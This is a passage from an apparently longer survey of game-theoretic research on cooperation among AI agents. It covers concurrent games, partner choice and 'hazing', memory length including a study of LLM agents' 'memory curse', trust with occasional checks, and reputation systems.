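In the running example, that is a drop from 2/3 to 1/3 when γ is 0.5. Reiter and colleagues found that as γ increased, the forgiveness rate that gave forgiving players the largest lead over a defector first rose and then fell. A little forgiveness stops defection from spreading when crosstalk is rare. When crosstalk is common, nothing can fully stop the spread, and keeping the defector's payoff low becomes more important.

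They also let strategies evolve by imitation and random exploration among 16 players, with b = 10 and γ = 0.5. Cooperative strategies evolved on a ring and on a square grid, but not when everyone played everyone else.

A program can avoid mixing up its partners by keeping a separate record for each. Spillover through learning is harder to prevent, because a learner that uses one policy for all its partners will apply what it learned against a defector to its games with the others.

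Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, let players decide whether to link their games instead of imposing crosstalk. Each simulated player played two donation games at once. It occasionally compared its payoff with what a randomly chosen alternative strategy would have earned, and the better the alternative looked, the more likely it was to switch. This is closer to individual learning than imitation is, although players could calculate what an alternative would earn without trying it. With the same partner in both games, players learned to cooperate fully only if the partner had cooperated in both, and cooperation rose. With different partners, they linked the games very little but cooperated less than players with a single game.

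In an experiment with 316 students in the UK, a second game reduced cooperation whether students played it with the same partner or with someone else. When giving up 2 points gave the other player 4, students with one game cooperated 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for those who played a second game with the same partner and 62.4 percent for those who played it with someone else. Crosstalk can't be the whole explanation, because the gap already existed in the first round, before any partner had made a move.

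## Does it help if agents can leave bad partners?

None of the agents discussed so far could choose their partners. If a trading agent can drop a partner that hides flaws, a cheat risks losing a relationship worth 2 per round. But the cheat can also leave before its partner retaliates, then cheat a stranger.

### Hit-and-run defection

Suppose every agent in a large market plays tit for tat, with b = 3 and c = 1, and nobody can look up a stranger's past. An agent that instead defects once on each partner and then moves on gets 3 every round, while honest agents get 2 from each other. Threatening to defect forever on a cheat doesn't deter it, because it leaves before its partner can retaliate. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, call such agents "serial defectors" and note that AI agents such as trading bots may find it easier than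 people to conceal their identity.

Their remedy is to make every new relationship start badly. Partners follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if one deviates, the other leaves, so both have to start again with someone else. The sequence opens with a "hazing" period of low payoffs, followed by lasting cooperation. In the donation game, hazing means that both agents defect. With one round of it, a serial defector gets 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, which averages 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by staying and cooperating. In general, h rounds of hazing deter very patient agents if

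h(b − c) > c,

because a defection gains c, and each round of hazing with the next partner costs b − c.

Games with intermediate actions allow a more gradual start. In one of Berker and Conitzer's examples, mutual defection gives each player 4, partial cooperation 5 and full cooperation 8. A player who defects on a full cooperator gains 6. Starting with one round of defection and one of partial cooperation is enough to deter this, because a defector who restarts with a new partner must repeat both rounds and loses 4 + 3 = 7 compared with full cooperation. Both players follow the same sequence in this example. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) extends the analysis to players in different positions, who may need different amounts of hazing.

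Hazing lowers honest agents' payoffs more when relationships often end for other reasons. Suppose a relationship survives each round with probability 0.8, and agents without a partner find a new one at once. One round in five is then the first with a new partner, so with one round of hazing, honest agents average 1.6 per round instead of 2. If b is 1.5, making hit-and-run unprofitable takes four rounds of hazing, and honest agents keep 41 percent of the gains from cooperation.

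The victim also loses more than the cheat. If A cheats B as soon as their hazing ends, A gains 1 and then loses 2 by hazing with its next partner, so it ends up 1 worse off. B loses 3 when A cheats and another 2 by hazing with someone new, for a total loss of 5.

Accidental defections do less damage when agents can leave. In long relationships with a 1 percent error rate, agents that leave after any defection and haze each new partner for one round get an average payoff of about 1.94 per round. That is as much as two players of win-stay, lose-shift get, and far more than two players of tit for tat.

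In evolutionary simulations, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025, *Repeated games with partner choice*) found that substantially more cooperation evolved when agents could leave their partners, even though the option to leave made it harder for partners to discipline each other. One reason was that cooperators ended up playing with each other.

### Out for tat

The simplest rule that brings cooperators together is out for tat, which means staying with a partner that cooperated and leaving one that defected. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, argue that out for tat is much easier to learn than tit for tat. An agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whether it plans to cooperate or to exploit its partner, and it loses little by leaving a defector.

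But leaving a defector helps only if the next partner is likely to be better. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out how much partners must differ. Their learners follow out for tat, and each has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts by gradient updates. Consider an episode of two rounds. If a learner cooperates in the first, it keeps a partner that also cooperated, and such partners are more likely than average to cooperate again. If it defects, it gets a random replacement. Cooperating therefore raises the next partner's chance of cooperating by exactly the variance of these probabilities across the population. Cooperation initially rises if

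b × variance > 2c,

since cooperating in both rounds costs 2c. If all the agents are alike, the variance is zero and cooperation falls. The variance can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than 8c. (The paper gives the weaker requirement b > 4c, but its own formula implies 8c.) Longer episodes relax the condition, because a good partner is worth more the longer the learner keeps it.

Learning can create the necessary variety. In simulations where every agent started out cooperating half the time, a higher learning rate let chance results create larger differences in how often the agents cooperated, and the population split into a cooperating group and a defecting one.

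### Learning how to treat a stranger

Those learners could not choose when to leave. In *Defection at First Sight* (2026), the same three researchers let agents learn both how to play and when to leave. Agents had no information about a new partner. Twenty agents played episodes of 20 rounds. In each round, both partners scored 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. After each round, either agent could end the relationship, and agents without a partner were paired at random. After the first round of a relationship, an agent could see its partner's last move and could treat these later rounds differently from the first.

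The agents used Q-learning. Each agent estimated the reward that would follow each action in each situation and updated these estimates after every episode. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tried the other.

Russell and colleagues ran 20 simulations. With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect. With the option to leave, learning went through five phases:

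1. **Up to episode 100:** Agents learn to defect on strangers. Many then stay whatever happens, because a new partner would probably defect too. Others leave if the stranger cooperated, which lets them exploit it and escape retaliation.
2. **Episodes 100 to 10,000:** Agents increasingly defect in later rounds as well. After those rounds, they tend either to leave whatever their partner did or to follow out for tat.
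3. **Episodes 10,000 to 100,000:** Out for tat becomes the most common rule for leaving after the later rounds.
4. **Episodes 100,000 to 1 million:** Unconditional cooperation and tit for tat replace constant defection in the later rounds.
5. **From episode 1 million:** Cooperation stabilises, reaching 75 percent by episode 5 million. About a quarter of agents still change partners each round.

The agents had arrived at hazing without anyone programming it. It needed no enforcement either, since defecting on strangers is sensible when strangers defect.

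Yet a single round of hazing shouldn't quite be enough with these payoffs. A serial defector gets 1, 5, 1, 5 and so on, which averages 3, the same as cooperating. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence this short can't support a cooperative equilibrium under Berker and Conitzer's rules. They think that in their population, leaving was worse than just having to start again with a new partner. Cooperators stayed together, so an agent that left a cooperator was likely to meet defectors. By episode 5 million in the simulation they examined closely, the remaining defectors could exploit only each other.

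Tit for tat alone could not have ended the hazing, because two agents that follow it from the second round on would copy each other's opening defection and keep defecting until one tried something else. Unconditional cooperators avoid this by forgiving the first defection, and out for tat protects them from partners that never cooperate in return.

When Russell and colleagues also let agents treat the first, second and later rounds differently, most agents defected in the first two rounds and became more cooperative from the third. Mutual cooperation reached only about 60 percent after 10 million episodes, even though two rounds of hazing should be a better deterrent than one. The researchers suggest that agents found it harder to learn which behaviour brought rewards in the long run because they had more strategies to choose from and changed partners frequently.

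### Seeing a stranger's last move

Leung and Turrini had earlier studied almost the same game, with the same payoffs and number of agents, but their agents could see a new partner's last move against somebody else. Nearly 80 percent of agents were cooperating by episode 100,000, and cooperation settled at about 85 percent by episode 200,000. In the study without this information, cooperation was about ten percentage points lower and took millions of episodes to stabilise. The two studies used different update rules, so the missing information may not explain the whole gap. Leung and Turrini's agents also learned to defect when they had to change partners at random, so the information was not enough by itself to sustain cooperation.

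In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents saw everyone's last move and could choose any other agent as a partner, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. At first, agents learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. Tit for tat then spread and made this less profitable, and after about 15,000 episodes most interactions were mutually cooperative. But a tit for tat agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself, so others were less likely to choose it. During the transition to mutual cooperation, unconditional cooperators earned the most because they benefited from tit for tat agents punishing defectors without having to do it themselves.

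In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) removed most of the information from this game. When agents remembered only how each of the others had last treated them, mutual cooperation stayed below 20 percent. It rose above 40 percent when both agents in a pair, not just the one that chose the other, learned from the encounter whom to choose. Mutual cooperation exceeded 90 percent in a population of 30 when one randomly selected agent also watched each game.

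Russell and colleagues' agents knew even less about strangers than the agents without observers did, but they cooperated much more. A likely reason is that they could leave bad partners. When agents can't refuse a partner that picks them, a defector can keep picking cooperators it has never met, which don't know to defect against it. An observer's warning therefore matters more in that setting than in one where victims can leave.

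### Refusing to play with a neighbour

In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) let agents refuse to play with a neighbour but not replace it with a stranger. They placed 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. In every round, an agent decided which neighbours to play with and whether to cooperate, and it had to make the same move against all of them. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to choose its move, and both networks used information from the last four rounds.

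Two agents that cooperated each got a payoff of 1, and an agent that defected against a cooperator got more. Agents got 0 in every other case, including when they didn't play. When the defector's payoff was 1.20, 98.7 percent of agents ended up cooperating, but at 1.26 only 29.4 percent did. In a comparison model where agents imitated successful neighbours and couldn't refuse to play, cooperation was only 54 percent even at 1.10. When agents could refuse, neighbouring cooperators already played each other 77 percent of the time in the first ten of 6,000 training episodes, while neighbouring defectors did so only 45 percent of the time. The gap between cooperators' and defectors' average number of connections then widened over the first half of training. Cooperators formed clusters that resisted defectors and then expanded.

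Cooperating was unusually low-risk in this game, because a cooperator lost nothing by meeting a defector, whereas in the donation game it would lose c. During training, the agents also compared their own payoffs with the population's average payoff for the other move, information that competing owners would be unlikely to share.

### Cheap exits, new identities and newcomers

A fee for starting a new relationship could replace hazing. In the running example, any fee above 1 would deter a patient serial defector. But a victim that leaves a cheat would also pay it, which gives agents a reason to put up with bad partners.

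Letting agents refuse partners with little penalty has the opposite risk. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated agents that chose and refused partners according to the payoffs they expected. Most populations evolved almost full cooperation. But when agents were intolerant of defection, or when refusal and isolation carried little penalty, some became "wallflower" populations in which nobody played with anybody. Others settled into a hazing-like pattern of a few defections followed by cooperation.

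Visible records deter cheats only if cheats can't discard their own. Suppose Leung and Turrini's agents could freely register under new names. If others treated a blank record as good, a cheat could change its name after every defection. If they treated it as bad, honest newcomers would be penalized for what cheats had done. Hazing also penalizes newcomers, but it works even when agents can change names freely, because it depends only on how long two agents have been together. A reputation that follows an agent to its next partner could spare established cooperators the hazing, though an honest newcomer would still look like a cheat with a new name.

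Hazing doesn't shut newcomers out for good, but they have to know how it works. Suppose an agent that plays ordinary tit for tat joins Russell and colleagues' population. It opens by cooperating, its partner defects, and some partners then leave. If the partner stays and plays tit for tat, the two take turns defecting, as they would after an accidental defection. If the partner follows out for tat and cooperates in the second round, the newcomer defects in retaliation for the first round, and the partner leaves.

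Russell and colleagues didn't test the effect of newcomers, because their 20 agents all learned together from the start. Cooperation in their simulations seems to have lasted because an agent that cheated its partner and left would mostly meet defectors. A steady supply of trusting newcomers could weaken that deterrent.

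## Does a longer memory build trust?

Press and Dyson, in the paper that introduced extortion, proved that an agent gains nothing by remembering more rounds than a partner whose strategy is fixed. This holds even though each round adds evidence of how the partner behaves, and an agent that remembers all of it should judge its partner better than one that remembers only the last round.

### Why extra memory can be useless

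Suppose X has a memory-one strategy, while Y bases each move on the whole history. Over a long game, Y cooperates at some average rate after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Now suppose we replace Y with an agent that remembers only the last round and cooperates at those four rates. X can't respond to the change, because it also looks only at the last round. Each outcome follows each other outcome as often as before, so both players' average payoffs stay the same.

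For example, suppose X plays tit for tat but forgives a third of defections, while Y repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once. With b = 3 and c = 1, Y averages 1.67 per round. It would average the same by cooperating at random two thirds of the time.

But the proof takes X's strategy as given, and X may have good reason to choose one with a longer memory. Win-stay, lose-shift has a one-round memory and deters defection only if b is at least 2c. If b is 1.2 and c is 1, defecting once saves a player 1, while each round of mutual defection earns the player only 0.2 less than mutual cooperation would. All-or-none can still deter defection at that ratio, but it needs a five-round memory.

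The proof also leaves out the problem of working out what kind of partner an agent has. After a round of mutual cooperation, a memory-one agent has to treat a reliable partner the same as one that chooses by coin toss. An agent that remembers 20 rounds can tell them apart, because a coin-tosser cooperates 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) found evidence that limited memory hurts memory-one strategies when they face several opponents, and that optimised strategies with longer memories can outperform them.

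### Memory in evolving populations

To spread through a population, a strategy also has to do well against itself. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) estimates how likely each of 164 strategies was to take over a population that played another. Strategies with long memories outperformed many that did well in two-player matches. However, some of the strategies best at resisting invaders used their memory for a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other. The handshake protects a group of copies but gives other cooperative strategies no way to earn their trust.

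In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025), agents play their neighbours on a network and imitate the successful ones. On one example network, most moves in a one-round game are cooperative only if b is more than ten times c. If the game never ends and nobody makes mistakes, the required ratio falls to 3.4 when agents respond only to their partner's last move, and to about 1.9 when they also consider their own. Remembering more rounds lowers it further. These figures assume that payoffs only slightly affect whom agents imitate. Longer memory is useful only in long relationships, and frequent errors reduce the benefit of repetition at every memory length.

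In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, remembering a second round made a clear difference mainly in games where players do best by taking turns. The study covers 289 two-player games in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player cooperates, it gets u and the defector gets 1 + v. When u + v exceeds 1, two players who alternate between these roles get a higher average payoff than two who always cooperate. This is true of most Snowdrift games, where a player's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does.

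When u = 1.5 and v = 1, a lone cooperator gets 1.5 and the defector gets 2, so players who swap roles every round average 1.75. A memory-one strategy can do this, and it is an equilibrium. But populations that started with random memory-one strategies usually evolved to keep the same roles from round to round. Players then compete for the better role, defecting while the other cooperates, and a player that always defects after mutual defection gets it more often. When two such players meet, they stay in mutual defection until one cooperates by mistake. If mistakes are rare, they spend half their time in mutual defection and average 0.875, less than if they had always cooperated. Players who swap roles can't invade at that point, a problem the study calls the "Hold-trap".

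With memory-two strategies, evolving populations reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games, because many of these strategies are stable and coordinate the two roles efficiently. This required large populations and frequent mutation. Under those conditions, memory-one strategies already reach the maximum in every prisoner's dilemma, so remembering a second round solved a coordination problem but added little where the problem was whether to trust.

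### Keeping a balance

An agent can take its whole history into account without storing every move. In *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (2022), Li and colleagues proposed a strategy that keeps a running count of how many more times the partner has defected than the player. The player cooperates as long as this difference does not exceed a tolerance, Δ.

If Δ is 0 and A defects by mistake, B defects once in return, and both go back to cooperating. If Δ is 1, B ignores A's first mistake, and a later mistake by B cancels it. With a 1 percent error rate, two such players average 1.96 per round in a long relationship when Δ is 0 and 1.97 when Δ is 1.

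Generous tit for tat also reaches 1.97, but only by forgiving two thirds of defections, which lets a constant defector collect 2 per round forever. Against a player with a tolerance of 1, the same defector gets 3 in each of the first two rounds and almost nothing afterwards. A tolerance of 1 also limits occasional cheating, because it allows only one unanswered defection in the whole relationship, while the agent that Peysakhovich and Lerer designed to watch its average reward would let a partner defect in almost 5 percent of rounds indefinitely.

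Li and colleagues found that the strategy enforces fair outcomes and can evolve in hostile environments. In an experiment, it also predicted people's behaviour better than several classical strategies did.

The weakness of a permanent count is that both players have to agree about what happened. Suppose the two trading agents use a tolerance of 1 and sometimes wrongly conclude that the other has hidden a flaw. After three such misreadings, they take turns defecting, and after a fourth, both defect permanently. Ordinary slips can't repair this, because they change both counts by equal and opposite amounts. An agent that can't observe its partner reliably would need to let old entries expire.

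### The memory curse

Language-model agents often receive a transcript of past rounds and have to decide what matters in it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of that transcript affects cooperation. They used seven open models, with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B among the largest. Each model played copies of itself in four games for up to 500 rounds, and could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers told the agents to maximise their long-run total and that another round would follow with probability 0.99. The agents wrote brief reasoning before each move. The researchers ran every combination three times.

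Two of the games were a prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game from the first section. The third was the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. The fourth was a trust game in which each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but one player can get 20 by defecting on a cooperator, who gets nothing.

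With no history, most agents mostly defected. Seeing just one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but seeing more often lowered it again. These are some of the cooperation rates, in percent:

| Rounds visible | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma** | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B, trust game** | 3.4 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| **Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods** | 3.8 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 45.8 |
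| **Llama-3.3-70B, public goods** | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cursed, and the other ten as immune because cooperation stayed at about 95 percent or more. Cooperation was lower with 80 rounds than with two in all 18 cursed combinations, and by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of them. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game, however, fell only from 37.8 percent to 34.8 percent. No model was immune in every game. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation collapsed in the trust game, but it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma once it could see any history.

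Payoffs sometimes fell much less than cooperation did. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation dropped from 88.9 to 8.0 percent, but its average payoff only fell from 4.85 to 3.97. The agents had apparently settled on claims of 4, which is far from mutual distrust. In the trust game, by contrast, Gemma-3-12B's average payoff fell from 8.59 to 5.19.

Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both then stay in the transcript and make further defection look like the established pattern. A two-round window soon drops them. In the cursed combinations, the agents also wrote relatively little about the future in their reasoning. But the researchers' list of forward-looking terms included phrases such as "mutual benefit" and "maintain cooperation", which agents already stuck defecting have less reason to use. The word counts therefore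 can't show whether the defection or the lack of attention to the future came first.

### Three tests of the cause

To test whether prompt length itself was the problem, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game transcript at 80 rounds but replaced all but the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent and Gemma-3-12B's from 9.5 to 84.0 percent, while GPT-OSS-20B's reached only 36.3 percent. The gains shrank as the transcript included more real rounds.

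So the content of the history mattered as well as its length. A long record of good behaviour also made Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-12B more willing to cooperate than a short record did, with rates well above the roughly 51 percent that each reached when it saw only two real rounds. The test doesn't offer a practical remedy, however, because an agent with a falsified record would have little protection against a cheat.

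In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, chosen because they were strongly forward-looking. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent. Cooperation also rose in three games that were not in the training data, from 85.3 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 percent in the trust game and from 16.6 to 95.9 percent in the Traveler's Dilemma. At other history lengths, cooperation still collapsed in some runs of the Traveler's Dilemma.

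This shows that training on one game can remove most of the curse in others. It is weaker evidence that thinking ahead removed it. Liu and colleagues didn't select the training examples by the move chosen, but about 98 percent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. They tested it only against copies of itself. Testing it against a constant defector would help to show whether its cooperation is conditional.

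The third test removed the written reasoning, and agents gave only their move. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated 100 percent of the time in the trust game, compared with 6.9 percent when it reasoned first. That was the largest gap at this history length. Averaging the published rates over all 28 combinations gives a more modest picture:

| | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
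|---|---|---|
| **With written reasoning** | 77% | 50% |
| **Without** | 75% | 60% |

Reasoning appears to make the curse worse, but it isn't the only cause. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 96.8 to 25.3 percent. Removing reasoning didn't always help, either. With 80 rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public good 53 percent of the time when it reasoned, but never when it answered directly.

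Another experiment mixed agents that saw two rounds of history with agents that saw 80. Liu and colleagues call the second group "grudge-holders" and blame them for the loss of cooperation. In a public goods group of three GPT-OSS-20B agents, the one with the short memory contributed 37.7 percent of the time and the two with long memories 5.0 percent. All three received the same share of the pot, so the short-memory agent earned about 0.33 less per round than the others. An owner choosing a memory length for its own benefit might well choose the longer one, even though groups in which every agent had a short memory did better.

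None of the seven models is among the strongest of 2026, and those may handle long histories differently. Having each model play copies of itself could also distort the results. Two copies are likely to interpret a defection the same way, so both may retaliate where one agent in a mixed pair would have forgiven.

### Checking less often

An agent that trusts its partner doesn't have to read a long transcript or check every move. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, by Han, Perret and Powers, models trust in this way. Their trusting agent is the forerunner of the one in the first section, which checks only occasionally once its partner has cooperated for long enough, so it needs to remember little more than whether its partner has earned its trust.

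In their evolutionary analysis, trusting strategies could outcompete tit for tat when checking had a non-negligible cost. They expect that cost to be higher when the partner is software, because its behaviour is harder to observe. If each check costs 0.5 in the running example, two tit for tat agents average 1.5 per round, while two agents that trust each other and check in 42 percent of rounds average 1.79. But if trust takes five rounds to develop and the continuation probability is 0.8, only about a third of relationships last long enough for either agent to benefit.

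Rare checks are enough to deter a partner from defecting permanently once it has won trust. Suppose each check has probability m, and the trusting agent defects forever after catching a defection. Permanent defection doesn't pay if

m ≥ c(1 − δ)/[δ(b − c)].

That is 12.5 percent of rounds at δ = 0.8 but only 0.5 percent at δ = 0.99, because a partner has more to lose in a longer relationship. Occasional cheating is harder to stop. As we saw in the first section, deterring a partner that defects once and then cooperates requires checking 42 percent of rounds at δ = 0.8, and still 34 percent at δ = 0.99.

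Demanding more rounds of good behaviour before trusting a partner doesn't deter an exploiter, because it earns the full reward for cooperation while it waits to be trusted. Checks also don't deter a partner that has already decided to leave after the current round. Partners may also keep trusting an agent after its behaviour changes. For example, if an owner replaces the model behind a trusted agent, its partners may check the new model as rarely as they checked the old one.

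## How can reputation replace personal experience?

In a market where 100 agents meet in random pairs every week, two particular agents meet about once every two years. Neither gains much by remembering how the other behaved. They will cooperate only if other agents respond to what each of them does.

### Contagion

Cooperation can work even when agents know nothing about each other. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) studied a community whose members meet at random, can't recognise one another and see only their own games. Each agent cooperates until it first sees a defection, then defects on everyone it meets. A single defection therefore spreads, because the cheat and its victim both defect on their next partners, who then do the same. In a community of 100, nearly everyone is defecting within about ten rounds.

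The threat of this collapse can deter a first defection, but players must be more patient than under tit for tat, because a cheat can exploit many partners before the contagion gets back to it. With b = 3 and c = 1, the continuation probability must be at least about 0.54 in a community of four and more than 0.8 in a community of 100, compared with 1/3 for tit for tat.

The victim may also prefer not to retaliate. It knows that perhaps only one other agent is defecting, so it can slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate. As Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*, a set of lecture slides, Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming that an agent loses far more by cooperating with a defector than it gains by defecting on a cooperator. The required loss becomes implausibly large as the community grows. In the donation game, the loss and the gain both equal c.

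Ellison solved this problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by adding amnesties. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all return to cooperating. Frequent amnesties make it less worthwhile to slow the contagion. Ellison set their frequency so that an agent is only just willing to cooperate while everyone else cooperates. Once somebody has defected, one more defector makes less difference, so a victim prefers to retaliate.

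Amnesties also let the community recover from mistakes, and Ellison showed that cooperation survives when mistakes are rare. In a large community, though, each agent's mistakes have to be very rare. If each of 100 agents defects by mistake in 1 percent of its moves, 63 percent of rounds contain at least one mistake. Amnesties can follow at most about a fifth of rounds, even in a very long game, because more frequent amnesties would make the threat of punishment too weak to deter cheating.

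Agents that never respond to incentives are a bigger problem. Heller and Mohlin show in *Observations on Cooperation* (2017) that a small share of agents with fixed strategies is enough to destroy contagion equilibria in almost every prisoner's dilemma. They think this helps explain why people in laboratory experiments don't behave as the theory predicts. The exceptions are games, such as the donation game, in which a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever its partner does. But even in those games, a single agent that always defects would restart the contagion after every amnesty.

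Markets with separate buyers and sellers add another difficulty when only sellers can cheat. A buyer that has been cheated gains nothing by refusing to buy from the next seller, who is probably honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a solution for large communities of very patient agents. Cheated buyers keep buying until an agreed period in which every seller cheats, when they lose nothing by refusing to buy. The owners of trading agents seem unlikely to agree to such a period.

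### What a good reputation is worth

Under contagion, agents punish everyone because nobody knows who cheated. If agents can learn how a stranger has treated others, they can refuse to help cheats but still help everyone else. This is indirect reciprocity. Researchers usually model it as a donation game, in which a donor decides whether to help a recipient, and observers then give the donor a good or bad reputation.

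Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate the value of a good reputation. Suppose an agent's reputation depends only on its latest act as a donor and on who the recipient was. Each agent is equally likely to be the donor or the recipient in its next game, so on average it is a recipient once before it next acts as a donor. If donors help only agents with good reputations, a good reputation is worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once.

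Now suppose a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q and helps if it doesn't know. A good reputation then makes a difference only a share q of the time, so it is worth qb. Helping costs c, so it pays if

qb > c, which means q > c/b.

In the running example, cooperators do better than constant defectors only if donors know who they are dealing with more than a third of the time. At exactly a third, a constant defector still gets help in two games out of three and averages 2, the same as a cooperator.

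In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), learners whose reputations are almost always visible can sustain cooperation if δ, the weight they put on the next round, exceeds c/b. If every agent gives and receives once per round, this condition and the one on q combine into δq > c/b. At δ = 0.8, q must be above 0.42. Here δ is the chance that an agent plays another round with anybody, rather than with the same partner as in tit for tat, so an agent that changes partners every week can still have a δ close to 1.

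### When is it acceptable to refuse?

The condition assumes that observers judge acts sensibly. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed a simple assessment rule called image scoring, under which helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one.

The problem is that an agent damages its own reputation by refusing to help a cheat. Suppose A meets B, and everyone knows that B hides flaws. If A refuses to help, it saves 1 but loses 3q because it gets a bad reputation. So whenever q is high enough to make helping honest agents worthwhile, helping cheats is worthwhile too. If agents act on this, cheats get as much help as anyone else and have no reason to stop cheating.

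Image scoring also fails when agents do refuse cheats, because every mistake sets off a chain of refusals. An agent with an undeserved bad reputation gets no help, the donor that refused it gets a bad reputation, and the next donor refuses that donor. If observers all share the same record and sometimes enter the wrong reputation in it, half of all agents eventually have bad reputations, however rare the errors are. Agents then average 1 per round, as two tit for tat players do after occasional slips. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews later models, which confirmed that image scoring can't stabilise cooperation when agents make mistakes.

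The remedy is to judge a refusal by the recipient's reputation. Under the rule called simple standing, an agent gets a bad reputation only by refusing to help a good recipient. Under stern judging, an agent also gets a bad reputation by helping a bad recipient.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for every rule of this kind that works. They allowed the assessment to depend on the act and on both agents' reputations, and the donor's choice to depend on both reputations, which gives 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now known as the leading eight, sustain full cooperation and resist invasion when errors are rare. The table shows how observers judge the donor:

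| | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps a good recipient** | Good | Good | Good | All good |
| **Refuses a good recipient** | Bad | Bad | Bad | All bad |
| **Good donor refuses a bad recipient** | Bad | Good | Good | All good |
| **Good donor helps a bad recipient** | Good | Good | Bad | Four good, four bad |
| **Bad donor helps a bad recipient** | Good | Good | Bad | Four good, four bad |
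| **Bad donor refuses a bad recipient** | Bad | Good | Good | Four good, four bad |

The leading eight rules agree on the first three rows, and any combination of answers in the last three is acceptable, which is why there are eight. All eight let a bad donor regain a good reputation by helping a good recipient. If the shared record is wrong 1 percent of the time, about 99 percent of agents have good reputations at any moment under each of these rules, compared with 50 percent under image scoring.

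Heller and Mohlin instead suggest leaving some acts off the record. In their model, agents see a few of a stranger's past moves. If they see only the stranger's moves against partners that cooperated, refusing to cooperate with a cheat can't harm anyone's reputation, and cooperation can be an equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma. Observers then don't need to know anyone's earlier reputation, but somebody has to record what both players did in each game.

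### One disagreement breeds others

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that the leading eight presuppose a central authority that tracks everyone's behaviour. Without one, agents form their own opinions and may disagree.

A mistake about one agent can lead to disagreements about others. Suppose D misreads an honest disclosure by B and decides that B is a cheat. D later refuses to help B and considers this justified. A and C think B is good, so they now think D is bad. When C refuses to help D, A approves, but any agent that didn't see D's refusal still thinks D is good and so condemns C.

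Stern judging is especially vulnerable to disagreements about reputation. Under this rule, donors help recipients they think are good and refuse the rest, and observers approve of a donor only if they would have done the same. An observer therefore thinks well of a donor only if they agree about the recipient, so two observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated populations in which a third of the agents used one of the leading eight rules, a third always cooperated and a third always defected. Agents saw 90 percent of other agents' games and misread 5 percent of what they saw. Agents using stern judging ended up with random opinions of everyone, and those using a rule called judging thought everyone was bad. Under four of the rules, agents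 considered between 31 and 50 percent of the defectors good. Agents using these four rules approve when a bad agent refuses to help another bad agent, so defectors could earn good reputations by refusing each other.

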